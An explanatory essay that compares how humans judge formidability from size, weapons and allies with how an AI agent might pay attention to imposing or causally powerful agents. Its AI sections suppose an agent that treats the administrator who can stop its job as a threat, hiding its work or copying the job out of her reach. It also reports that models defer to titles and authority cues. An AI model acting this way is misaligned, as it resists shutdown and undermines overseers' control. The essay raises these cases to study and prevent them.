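# Would an AI Pay Attention to Imposing Agents or to Powerful Ones? Inherited Formidability Heuristics and Instrumental Reasons

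## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People judge how dangerous and how important others are partly from size, strength, voice and bearing. This habit evolved when physical strength decided many conflicts. *Human Male Body Size Predicts Increased Knockout Power* reviews research in which people also rated larger men as better leaders and more persuasive. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has no body to injure in a fight, but other agents can still help or hinder almost anything it is trying to do. Most current systems also learned from human-written text, which contains people's judgments of one another. Such a system might therefore pay attention to agents that look powerful, to agents that are powerful, or to both, and the difference affects how safely people can use it.

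### The guard and the administrator

Suppose a company's AI agent is running a computation that takes three weeks. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Two people regularly pass through the machine room. One is a very tall, loud security guard who has no login and no say over the servers. The other is a soft-spoken system administrator whom visitors tend to overlook, but she can stop the computation with one command. The agent has a camera and a microphone, so it can see and hear both of them.

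Most AI agents deal with others only through text, so the example also has a text version. Two accounts post in the agent's message channel. One calls itself "Supreme Director", writes in capitals and demands immediate replies, but has no permissions on any system. The other has a dull name, posts lines like "restarting node 4 at 18:00", and has the permissions needed to end the job. A title and a tone replace height and a loud voice. This substitution is realistic, since *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which more certain wording, or a role that suggested authority, made language models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user regardless of the facts.

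Formidability is an individual's ability to harm others in a conflict, originally by fighting. In *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)*, Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder (2012) use the word interchangeably with resource-holding potential, the biologists' term for an animal's capacity to win a contest over a resource. It depends on size, strength, age, health, allies and, in humans, weapons. The guard is formidable in this sense because he would probably win a fight with anyone in the building.

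Imposingness is how powerful or threatening an agent appears from surface cues such as size, voice, title or tone, regardless of what it can actually do. The guard is imposing too, but appearance and ability can differ even among professional fighters. *Roar of a Champion* reports that the loudness and pitch of mixed martial arts fighters' voices predicted how well listeners thought they could fight, but not their success. The "Supreme Director" account is a clearer example because it looks imposing but has no power to harm anyone.

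An agent's causal power is how much its choices can change the outcomes that matter to the agent observing it. If the finished computation is worth 100 to the AI agent and a stopped one is worth 0, the administrator's choice to stop the job or leave it alone makes a difference of 100. The guard's choices make a difference of 0, because the result is the same whatever he does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. On that reading, a technician who could only raise the chance of failure by 30 percentage points would make a difference of 30.

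Causal power depends on who is observing. The guard has a great deal of it over a burglar at the door, while the administrator has hardly any. Causal power also differs from authority, since a thief who steals the administrator's password gains her causal power over the job but no right to use it.

A heuristic is a quick rule that gives a usable answer from little information. People use the formidability heuristic to judge how threatening or important someone is from cues of size and strength. Quick rules produce both false alarms and misses. The essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which proposes brain circuits behind people's reactions to one another, gives the example of an innate spider detector that fires at harmless spiders but misses a venomous one that sits still and looks odd. Similarly, someone relying on the formidability heuristic in the machine room would react to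 the guard and overlook the administrator.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of cue a spurious feature. It predicts the right answer in training but does not cause it, so it can mislead when conditions change. In most companies, people with grand titles have more power than people without them. A system trained on those companies' records would therefore do well by judging power from titles, but it would misjudge the "Supreme Director".

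In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that learned to pursue a stand-in for its goal. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue the keys as well as the chests. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge would make this mistake, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, when asked, immediately explained why hoarding keys was pointless. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it when nobody asks. Language models shift their judgments in response to credentials and affiliations that provide no evidence, according to research surveyed in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026).

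### How a language model is trained

Most of today's AI agents have at their core a large language model, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document (a novel, a news article, a forum thread, a piece of code) and predicts what comes next. Each error slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Prediction of this sort involves a lot of psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda and David each believe and intend. Similarly, in a scene where a huge man shouts in a hotel lobby and the clerk finds him a room, a model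 that predicts the clerk's next line well has learned something about how people respond to such men.

The next stage is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or carries out tasks, people or software score the results, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

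Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that models show human traits that developers had no apparent reason to train for. One of Anthropic's Claude models, put in charge of a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. The researchers are unsure how complete their account is, and these examples are very different from deference to tall people. But they do make it plausible that human traits can carry over into a finished system where they serve no purpose.

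### What instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as gaining resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Tarsney names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the thesis's most prominent advocates. Besides resources, the usual candidates are survival, information and keeping one's options open. For example, an agent that models proteins and an agent that forecasts sales have unrelated purposes, but neither can finish its work if someone switches it off halfway.

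Thorstad objects that many statements of the thesis conflate two claims: that a certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents will in fact pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI agent with several goals could hold back in the same way.

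The debate is mostly about whether AI systems would seek power of their own. Attention to other agents' power is a more modest matter, connected to that debate by the usefulness of information. If the administrator can end the job, then knowing her plans is useful for almost any job.

### Two sources and what could come of them

An AI might pay attention to the guard or to the administrator for either of two reasons. The first, the inherited source, is that the AI gives weight to imposing agents because it learned human judgments or because its designers gave it human-like drives. The second, the instrumental source, is that paying attention to powerful agents helps the AI achieve its goals.

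An AI with human-like drives is a less remote possibility than it may sound. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considers the possibility that someone will build an AI that works by algorithms similar to the brain's, with innate drives as the reward that guides its learning. The essay also suggests that people have an innate reaction that raises arousal around a tall person, who could win a fight, and that they separately learn who can affect their lives. Through that learning, a short boss can have much the same effect on them as a tall stranger. These details are conjecture, but they offer a reason not to assume that an AI's attention to others must come only from innate reactions or only from learning.

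A learning system might drop the human cues. It would still have information about tall men and grand titles from its training text, and could write a convincing scene about them, but it would give the guard no weight when deciding what to do. It might instead keep the cues, and answer the "Supreme Director" at once while the terse account waited. Or it might build an analogue, a new shortcut based on cues that track power in its own surroundings, such as which accounts have administrator rights, who pays for the computing, and whose messages tend to arrive shortly before a job stops. A system could also mix these, for example by ignoring height, responding to titles and keeping a list of everyone able to revoke its access.

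An analogue would still be a heuristic, with spurious features of its own. If every administrator's account name has so far begun with "adm", an agent may watch for that prefix and overlook the first administrator whose account name lacks it.

An agent's use of titles does not by itself show whether it absorbed the habit from human text or has purely instrumental reasons for it. Titles are often informative, and reading one takes no effort, whereas checking permissions takes a query and perhaps a delay. An agent with purely instrumental reasons might keep using titles for that reason alone.

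### Three things "attention" can mean

"Attention" has its everyday meaning here, not its meaning in language model engineering, where it names a mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input. The everyday meaning covers three kinds of behaviour.

An agent can gather information about an administrator by looking up her permissions, reading her maintenance schedule and noting when she is online. It can also treat her as a threat, by hiding its work from her or copying the job to a machine she can't reach. Or it can defer to her, changing its answer or its course because of who she is. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) measured deference by having pairs of models rate film reviews, learn each other's supposed status, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. Deference was the rate at which a model moved toward its partner's rating because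 of status cues rather than information about the task.

In a confrontation between two animals, these behaviours occur together. As Fessler and colleagues put it, an animal sizes up its rival to decide whether to fight, flee or appease, so one assessment governs both wariness and giving way. The behaviours separate more easily in ordinary human life, where people judge how much someone matters separately from how hostile that person is. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of someone who feels equally warm toward a neighbour and a boss but finds that every exchange with the boss has higher stakes.

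For the AI agent, gathering information about the administrator is mostly diligence, because an agent that knows about the 18:00 restart can save its progress at 17:55. People concerned with keeping AI under human control worry about the agent treating her as a threat. How much the agent should defer depends on the person and the subject. It should stop the job if she orders it to, but it should judge her opinion of the statistical method by the reasons she gives.

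Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its Claude models to behave, does not base deference on how imposing an agent is or how much causal power it has. Whether Claude should treat someone as an operator (a business building on the model) or as a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, but should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause. Thieves who stole the model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, would have great causal power over it but, under the document, no legitimate claim to oversee it. By that standard, neither the "Supreme Director's" title nor the password thief's power is a reason for deference.

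### Why the source matters in practice

The two sources lead to different errors. An agent with inherited attention will overrate the guard and underrate the administrator, and may keep doing so even when permission records that would correct it are available. Anyone could exploit it with a title and a firm tone. An agent with instrumental attention will rank the two incorrectly only if it has a false belief about who can do what, which a forged permission record could produce. Its more serious failure is that it may correctly work out that the administrator can stop the job, and then try to prevent her from doing so.

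Developers can correct inherited attention by adding training examples in which titles and permissions vary independently, or by having other software verify a sender's permissions before a message reaches the agent. These measures do little about an agent that tracks causal power, and accurate permission records would even help it find the one person it has reason to evade. For that agent, developers have to change what it gains from interfering, for instance by training it to accept a legitimate stop as a satisfactory result, or else limit what it can do to the administrator and her tools.

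Research on current models suggests that treating one cause of a behaviour can leave another in place. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines two behaviours that look similar from outside. A model may give a wrong answer because a supposedly verified source endorses it or because the user does. The study identified a pattern of internal activity for each behaviour and removed the patterns one at a time. Each removal mainly affected the model's response to the cue used to find that pattern, and the paper concludes that a model trained not to defer to users can still defer to a misleading source. The experiment compares two kinds of cue and does not test where either response came from, so it is only a parallel. A developer who trains an agent to ignore the "Supreme Director" could similarly produce one that passes every test involving titles and still treats the administrator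 as an obstacle.

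## How size came to stand for fighting ability, and how well people read it

Humans judge others by their size, and many animals do something similar. Red deer stags roar at each other before they lock antlers, and Dall sheep rams assess each other's horns. Often one animal leaves before either gets hurt. In the 1970s, biologists worked out how an animal benefits from giving way like this, and psychologists later used their theory to study people.

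### Contests between unequal animals

The theory's central idea is resource-holding potential, or fighting ability, which *Resource Holding Potential* (Allen, 2019) attributes to an animal's form and physiology. The biologist Geoff Parker introduced the idea in 1974, after watching male dung flies fight over females on fresh cattle droppings. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) explains that he first called it resource-holding power because he was thinking of a male holding on to a female against competitors. The best-known model of the time, by John Maynard Smith and George Price, assumed that the two contestants were equal in every respect, but in the fights Parker had watched, one fly was usually larger or already had the female.

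Parker distinguished differences in fighting ability from differences in what the prize is worth to each contestant. A starving animal gains more from a meal than a well-fed one does, so it can be worth fighting longer for, even against a stronger opponent. *Dung fly struggles*, a later paper on the same flies, supported this. It reports that a male guarding a female fought less persistently the longer he had been guarding her, and so the fewer eggs she had left to lay. Attackers seemed unable to tell how many eggs remained.

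Parker also argued that animals use the less dangerous parts of a contest, such as pushing, to find out who would win a serious fight. According to Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, this explains why some contests still turn dangerous, because pushing may not reveal which of two closely matched animals is stronger.

### Why it pays to yield to the larger animal

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, worked out what animals should do when they differ in some visible way. Their starting point was a simple model now known as the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize. A Hawk fights until its opponent retreats or one of them gets hurt. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. The payoffs measure changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10, they are:

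| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 2 |

Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so they average −3. Two Doves each have an even chance of getting the prize, so they average 2.

A population of Doves would not last, because a Hawk among them would get 4 from every meeting. A population of Hawks would not last either, because a Dove among them would get 0 while the Hawks averaged −3. The population settles where both do equally well. If a proportion *p* of animals play Hawk, a Hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a Dove averages 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury, and everyone then averages 1.2. Biologists call this mix an evolutionarily stable strategy, because no rare alternative can do better and spread. It is still wasteful, because two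 Hawks meet in 16% of contests, and without their injuries the average would be 2.

Suppose that animals can compare sizes. An assessor fights if it is larger and yields if it is smaller, so when two assessors meet, the larger one takes the prize and neither gets hurt. An assessor that is larger in half of these meetings gets an average payoff of 2.

A lone Hawk among assessors does worse than they do. Half the time it is the larger, so its opponent yields and it gets 4. The other half, it is the smaller and its opponent fights. If size decides fights, the Hawk loses 10 each time, so its overall average is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If size has no effect on who wins, it loses 3 on average in those fights, so its overall average is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. Both are well below the assessors' average of 2. A lone Dove also does worse, averaging 1, because it gets 2 when it is the larger and 0 when it is the smaller.

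A cue can therefore settle contests by convention alone, much as drivers at a junction give way to traffic from one side. Even if size is unrelated to fighting ability, the smaller animal has a good reason to yield, because the other animal's larger size still predicts that it will fight. Similarly, if everyone in the machine room makes way for the guard, and the guard has come to expect it, a newcomer may have a practical reason to do the same, whatever the guard's real abilities.

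In theory, the opposite convention, in which the smaller animal always fights and the larger always yields, can be stable too. If winning is worth 4 and injury is worth −10, a larger animal that broke this rule would gain only if it won more than about 71% of its fights. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a rule paradoxical and doubt that it occurs in nature. Wherever it could be stable, the common-sense rule that the smaller animal yields could also be stable, and populations are more likely to evolve towards that one.

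Their analysis also separates uncertainty about which animal is larger from uncertainty about whether the larger one would win. If animals can see clearly which of them is larger, contests usually end peacefully, even if size is a poor guide to who would win. If they often misjudge which of them is larger, both may think they have the advantage, and they fight.

Animals can also learn about each other during a contest. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined rams butting heads in rounds for a prize worth 10 points. A ram lost 1 point for losing the first round, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. If the stronger ram won every round, the weaker one should leave after its first loss. If the stronger ram won 70% to 80% of rounds, a ram should continue until it lost the third. If the rams were equally strong, 28% should leave after losing the first round and the rest should continue until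 they lost the fourth.

### Do real animals settle contests by convention?

Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment that seemed to show butterflies following a convention. Male swallowtails in California wait for females on hilltops, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, so that each was the occupant whenever he was there. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight.

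Other evidence is less favourable. In an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, researchers removed the male occupying a patch of sunlight and released him once another had moved in. The new occupant always won, as the theory predicted. But Leimar and McNamara report that males in the wild that left their patches for a while usually won them back. Males that had recently met females near a patch also fought longer for it. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win because they are stronger or value the resource more. Parker accepts the proof of the convention result for Hawk-Dove contests, but as a naturalist he finds it unlikely that animals would rely on a cue unrelated to strength or need.

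Body size has a further problem as a pure convention. The calculation assumed that each animal was the larger in half of its meetings. That assumption is reasonable for ownership, because the same animal can be the owner in one meeting and the intruder in the next, but a small adult is the smaller animal in nearly every meeting. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that where breeding depends heavily on winning contests, animals will not evolve to respect a cue that always makes them lose. An animal that won't breed unless it wins has little to lose by fighting. Young honeybee queens are an extreme case, as they fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony. So if small animals keep yielding to large ones, the most likely reason is that size helps in a fight.

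### When bluffing pays

If opponents yield to size, an animal gains by looking larger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker use the word "bluff" for features such as manes and crests that add more to apparent fighting ability than to actual fighting ability. They considered a population where the larger animal always wins a fight and equals play the 40% mixture. With the same values for the prize and for injury as before, an honest animal averages 1.2 against an equal and gets 0 against a larger opponent.

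If a cautious bluffer has a mane that makes it look one size larger but still acts according to its true size, it averages 2.8 against equals, because they yield to it, and 1.2 against opponents one size larger, because they take it for an equal and often only display. A bolder bluffer that acts as large as it looks gets 4 against equals but averages only 0.08 against larger opponents, because it gets into some fights that it is sure to lose. In this model, the cautious bluffer always does better than an honest animal, as long as opponents can't detect the bluff without a fight.

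One limit on bluffing is the resources it takes. A mane is worth growing only if it makes an animal look bigger using fewer resources than real growth would. Some signals are hard to fake. Leimar and McNamara say it is well established that a stag's roar reliably indicates his size or strength, because a weak animal would find a strong animal's roar too demanding, or even impossible, to produce. A patch of dark feathers takes far fewer resources, so something else has to keep it reliable, and biologists have altered such badges to find out what happens to birds that exaggerate their fighting ability.

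The risk of a fight also limits bluffing. An animal that pretends to be keen to fight may meet an opponent that really is, and the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that this risk can be enough to make the pretence a losing strategy. This limit works only if some contests do turn into fights. Closely matched rivals therefore matter, because their fights show whether an animal that looks impressive can fight well.

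An animal that can see through a bluff gains when a mane hides a real difference in strength, but it will sometimes start a fight with an equal whose mane would have made others yield peacefully. If the two kinds of meeting are equally common, Maynard Smith and Parker find that selection favours this ability only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. In the example the harm is two and a half times that value, so the bluff would survive even though animals could learn to detect it. Bluffs may therefore last longer where testing them risks worse injury.

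### How well people judge strength from photographs

The theory predicts that if human ancestors often fought, natural selection should have made people good at judging who is strong before a fight starts. Sell, Cosmides and colleagues (2009) tested this with photographs in *Human adaptations for the visual assessment of strength and fighting ability*. They expected people to notice upper-body strength in particular, because it powers both punches and hand-held weapons.

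For the main study, the researchers recruited 59 male students from a university gym in California. They photographed each man in gym shorts with a neutral expression, then tested his strength on weight machines with arm curls, abdominal crunches, chest presses and a pulling exercise. His score combined the heaviest weights he could lift ten times. Raters saw pictures of the whole person with an experimenter standing alongside to show height, the same pictures with the face removed, or only the face, cropped below the jaw and enlarged to a standard size.

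Separate groups of 34 to 36 students rated the strength of the men in each set of pictures, from 1 to 7. Another 37 students looked at the whole-person photographs and rated how likely each man would be to win a fight. Three further studies repeated the strength ratings with different people in the photographs, again using Californian students as raters. The correlations between average rated strength and measured upper-body strength were as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

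| People in the photographs | How researchers measured strength | Whole person | Body only | Face only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 men from a Californian gym | Four weight machines | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 109 male Californian students | Chest-and-arm press, biceps size, self-rating | – | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 146 female Californian students | Chest-and-arm press, biceps size, self-rating | – | 0.51 | 0.21 |
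| 53 Tsimane men, Bolivia | Chest, shoulder and grip strength, biceps size | – | – | 0.52 |
| 28 Andean men, Argentina | Chest-and-arm press, biceps size | – | – | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.71 means that the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in the men's strength, which is impressive for ratings of a small, still photograph. But these figures use the average of many people's ratings, which cancels out some individual errors. The correlation for a typical single rater is a better estimate of how well one person can judge a stranger's strength, and it was lower, at about 0.50 for whole-person and body photographs and 0.27 for faces.

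The Tsimane live by foraging and growing crops, and the Andean men came from herding villages. The raters judged these unfamiliar faces about as accurately as American ones. The Tsimane men were aged 19 to 77, so some of that accuracy could have come from giving older men lower ratings. When the researchers controlled for age, height and weight, a typical rater's accuracy for the Tsimane faces fell from 0.30 to 0.18.

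Raters also seemed to look for the kind of strength that matters most in a fight. In the gym sample, upper-body strength predicted how strong a man's face looked and leg strength did not, even though the pictures showed neither arms nor legs.

Sell and colleagues found that measured strength had a larger effect on ratings of whole-person photographs (0.50) than height did (0.36). Still, among men of equal measured strength, raters thought the taller ones were stronger. Height was only weakly correlated with how much the gym men could lift (0.23), and it gave no extra information once the researchers knew the size of a man's flexed biceps. A tall man has a longer reach, which may help in a fight, so the raters were not necessarily wrong to think him dangerous, but they did overestimate his strength. Sell and colleagues suggest that people may use height for a first estimate, since it is easy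 to see from far away, and revise it as the person comes closer.

Muscle is an imperfect guide too. In *Muscularity and Strength Affect Individual Variation in Self-Perception of Fighting Ability*, Muñoz-Reyes, Polo and colleagues (2019) measured 363 Chilean men and found that upper-body muscle explained only about a third of the variation in grip strength. Grip uses a limited group of muscles, so the result may understate what a muscular man can do. The more muscular men also thought themselves better fighters, even after the researchers accounted for grip strength, possibly because other people avoid fighting them.

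### From looking strong to winning fights

The stronger a man looks, the better people think he would fight. In the gym study, average ratings of strength and fighting ability correlated at 0.96, even though different people made the two sets of ratings. This shows that people judge fighters by how strong they look, but because both ratings are opinions, it doesn't show that those judgments are accurate.

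The researchers also asked the men how many fights they had been in over the previous four years, including shoving matches. Men whom the raters thought tougher reported more fights, but the correlation was only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The number of fights is also a rough measure of ability, because a good fighter may get into many fights if he expects to win, or few if nobody challenges him. And 42% of the men reported no fights, so the measure can't distinguish the better fighters among them.

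Professional fighters' records of wins and losses should provide a better test. Třebický, Fialová and colleagues (2019), in *Predictors of Fighting Ability Inferences Based on Faces*, photographed the heads of 44 Czech mixed martial arts fighters from every side. 94 raters viewed the life-size images and judged how successful each man would be in a physical confrontation. Their ratings were not significantly related to the proportion of fights each man had won. But they gave higher ratings to heavier men and to men who performed better in a short, intense exercise test, so they did get some physical information from the faces.

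Earlier studies gave more evidence that people can judge fighting ability from appearance. Little and colleagues found that people who saw the faces of two opponents from a past fight tended to pick the winner. Another study by Třebický's group found that more successful fighters looked more aggressive, but that people's ratings of fighting ability matched success only among heavyweights.

Faces may still reveal something about fighting ability, despite the Czech result. With only 44 fighters, a correlation would have to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The fighters' records also measure something different from what the raters judged. The men weighed from 61 to 112 kilograms, and the sport generally matches opponents by weight. A heavy man with a poor record has mostly lost to other heavy men, and he might still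 beat a successful fighter half his size. The raters may have been right to favour him, but comparing their ratings with win rates would not reveal this.

The same problem affects research on voices. Třebický and colleagues cite studies in which people inferred fighting ability from the voice, but in *Roar of a Champion*, professional fighters' voices did not predict their success. When everyone is trained and opponents are of similar weight, the remaining differences in skill may be hard to hear or see. Size and strength are probably more informative in an ordinary dispute between strangers, but staging fights to test this would be unethical.

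### Do people everywhere read faces the same way?

Sell and colleagues photographed men from three countries, but all their raters were students in California. In *Cross-cultural perception of strength, attractiveness, aggressiveness and helpfulness of Maasai male faces*, Butovskaya, Rostovtseva and colleagues (2024) used 1,540 raters from Tanzania, the Czech Republic, Russia, Pakistan, China and Mexico. They made an average portrait of young Maasai men from Tanzania and altered its shape to match the features associated with a very weak or very strong grip.

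Overall, raters gave the weak portrait the lowest scores for strength, though the difference was larger among Czech, Chinese, Russian and Mexican raters than among Tanzanians and Pakistanis. This suggests that people in very different places respond to similar facial cues. It does not show how accurately they would judge real men, because the two altered portraits lay four standard deviations from the average, much more extreme than the faces people normally see.

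The raters also thought the weak face was the most aggressive and the least helpful, so a person can seem strong without seeming hostile. Someone who looks at faces for signs of danger may be more wary of the weaker man.

Researchers disagree more about the shape of the face, usually measured as its width divided by its height. Balolia, Baughan and Massey (2024) review the dispute in *Relative facial width, and its association with canine size and body mass*. Many studies have linked wider faces to aggression, upper-body strength or fighting ability. A smaller number have found little connection with how people behave, although observers still expect men with wide faces to be aggressive. Some of the researchers who doubt the connection suggest that wide faces used to be a useful warning but no longer are. If wide faces evolved through fights between men, men should generally have relatively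 wider faces than women, but the sex difference varies, and among the Buryats of Siberia women have the relatively wider faces.

Balolia and colleagues measured 86 chimpanzee and bonobo skulls to test the idea that a wide face can replace large canine teeth as a visible threat. Animals with wider faces did have shorter canines across the whole sample, but when the animals were separated by sex and by species or subspecies, the relationship was significant only in the nine male bonobos. This is too little evidence to settle what wide faces mean in people. If the critics are right, a wide face makes a man imposing without making him more formidable.

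### Could people learn these cues in childhood?

Learning could also explain these findings. Children see large people lift, push and overpower small ones every day, so they could work out who tends to win without any evolved mechanism for judging fighters. Sell and colleagues reply that boys play-fight much more than girls, yet women judged men's strength as well as men did. They add that raters were no better with faces from their own culture, despite having seen thousands of times more of them.

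Neither reply rules out learning. A girl can watch fights without joining in, and she has other reasons to notice which men are strong. If strength affects faces in similar ways everywhere, cues that people learned from their neighbours would also work on strangers from another continent.

Infants have had less time to learn a link between size and winning. *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments* describes a 2011 experiment by Thomsen and colleagues with infants aged 10 to 13 months. The infants watched a large and a small character try to cross a platform in opposite directions, so that one had to give way. They looked longer when the large character gave way than when the small one did. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the large character to win.

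Infants of about this age can also use information other than size to predict who will win a conflict. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, which was not a repeat of the size experiment, infants aged 9 to 12 months watched a conflict between two characters of the same size, each from a group of three. They expected one character to win only if its group could see the conflict and the other's could not. When one group had three members and the other had two, but a barrier hid the conflict from both groups, the infants had no clear expectation.

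Children seem to pick up subtler signs of rank later. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* reviews studies in which three-year-olds judged status from who made decisions and who got more resources. Children began to use posture and gaze direction only at five or six. That order fits an early sensitivity to size followed by years of learning about social life. It would also fit if the sensitivity to size were learned, since size is easier to notice than posture and its effects are easier to see.

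The infant studies suggest that people probably don't need language, schooling or experience of fighting to connect size with winning. The studies cannot show that the connection is innate, because a ten-month-old has had time to learn a lot about size. An infant who has watched adults pick up toddlers and move them out of the way might well be surprised to see the large character back down.

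## How people extend the size heuristic to weapons, allies and rank

Adults, like the infants in those experiments, expect size to bring power. They also tend to imagine a bigger body when they learn that someone is powerful. Knapen, Blaker and Pollet (2017), in *Size, skills, and suffrage*, review studies in which people judged a man to be taller after hearing that he had high status or seeing him act dominantly. When people judged the heights of three Canadian party leaders before and after the 1988 election, the winner seemed taller afterwards and the losers shorter.

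### One mental image for many kinds of advantage

The anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook explain this with the formidability representation hypothesis. They propose that the mind combines everything that makes an opponent formidable, from size to allies, into a single picture of the opponent's body. The picture grows when the odds get worse and shrinks when they improve, so the mind represents a small man with a gun as a larger man. Someone facing a possible fight, who usually has to decide quickly, can then consult the picture instead of weighing every factor again.

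*Interactive Effects of Cognitive Representations of Formidability and Technology* (Fessler, 2014) is a report to the US Air Force, which funded the research. It describes the observer's mental picture of an opponent as a continually updated summary of how well the opponent could fight compared with the observer, how likely he is to attack, and what the observer stands to lose. For example, parents imagined a potential attacker as more physically imposing than people without children did, even when their children were elsewhere.

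The hypothesis is about an internal summary, not eyesight. Fessler and Holbrook expect vision to stay accurate, because a person who misjudged the reach of an opponent's arm would be bad at both fighting and running away. Their experiments therefore show people only a hand or a face, so that they have to imagine the rest of the body.

Fessler and colleagues favour the view that the link between size and winning is partly innate and partly learned, but they accept that either explanation alone would also fit their results.

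### Guns, straps and friends

In their weapons experiments, Fessler and colleagues showed American adults photographs of men's hands holding various objects and asked them to guess each man's height and size. The participants thought the study was about whether hands reveal height. The researchers chose men with nearly identical hands and had them swap objects, so the hands could not explain the results. Participants thought a man holding a handgun was taller than a man holding a drill, a small saw or a caulking gun.

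A survey of 338 adults found no significant difference in height between gun owners and other people, so a real difference probably doesn't explain the result. Participants might also have associated guns with muscular film heroes, or assumed that it takes a strong man to control the recoil. To test these explanations, the researchers ran another experiment with a kitchen knife, which takes no special strength to use and which 71% of people in a separate survey associated with women. Participants still judged a man with the knife to be taller, larger and more muscular than a man with a builder's paintbrush, which 92% associated with men. Associations did have some influence, since a man holding a toy squirt gun seemed shorter than the man with the paintbrush.

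In *Bound to Lose*, Fessler and Holbrook (2013) changed only the observer's situation. They strapped 46 male students to a weighted chair by the ankles, forearms and elbows, and asked them to judge an angry man's size and muscularity from a picture of his face. Each student also judged a similar face while sitting in the chair unstrapped. The students thought the angry man was taller and larger when they were strapped in, but not significantly more muscular.

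The students also judged themselves to be shorter when strapped in. An assistant moved a laser dot up a blank pole, and each student said "stop" when he thought it had reached his own standing height. On average, they stopped it about 3.5 inches lower when strapped in. A second experiment used a wobbling balance board instead of straps. Men who found it hard to stand on also imagined a taller, larger and more muscular opponent.

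In *Friends Shrink Foes*, Fessler and Holbrook (2013) approached men on the streets of Santa Monica, California, and showed them a cropped photograph of a man with a gun, described in the caption as a convicted terrorist. Men who were out alone imagined him as more formidable than men who were out with friends did. But stronger men might be more likely to go around in groups, so the second experiment included only men who were already in groups. A coin flip decided whether each man answered near his friends or behind a barrier about 100 yards away. The isolated men again imagined a more formidable opponent. On a combined score for height, size and muscularity, the presence of friends accounted for 6% of the variation in the first experiment and 8% in the second.

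The differences in estimated height were as follows:

| Comparison | Participants | Difference in inches | Share of variation in height estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent holds a handgun, not a drill | 424 adults | 1.42 | 2% |
| Opponent holds a larger handgun, not a drill | 628 adults | 0.52 | 3% |
| Opponent holds a kitchen knife, not a paintbrush | 541 adults | 0.57 | 9% |
| Observer is strapped to a chair, not free | 46 men | 0.94 | 12% |
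| Observer is on a balance board, not the ground | 45 men | 1.05 | 9% |
| Observer is alone, not with friends | 149 men | 1.59 | 4% |
| Observer is isolated by a coin flip, not near friends | 58 men | 0.71 | Not significant |

The percentages for weapons cover all the objects in each experiment, not just the two in the table. Except in the two experiments with friends, the same people gave estimates under each condition. The percentages from these other experiments exclude lasting differences between people, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages for friends.

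### How closely the image follows real power

These results suggest that the human heuristic responds to more than bodies. A man can do more to someone with a knife and get away with more when he has friends, and people's mental images changed in the right direction in both cases. To that extent, the heuristic already tracks something like causal power, at least the power to win a fight.

But it does so crudely. The convicted terrorist in the photograph could do practically nothing to the men in Santa Monica, whether or not they had friends nearby. The number of friends also had no detectable effect, although a man with six friends is much safer in a fight than a man with one. Fear may follow the odds more closely. *Fear in groups* reports experiments in which people's fear fell as group size increased. Its five studies had 3,652 participants in total, so they could detect smaller effects.

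The image also doesn't closely follow how deadly a weapon is. People rated a handgun as far more lethal than a large saw, but they didn't think the man with the larger handgun was significantly taller or larger than the man with the saw.

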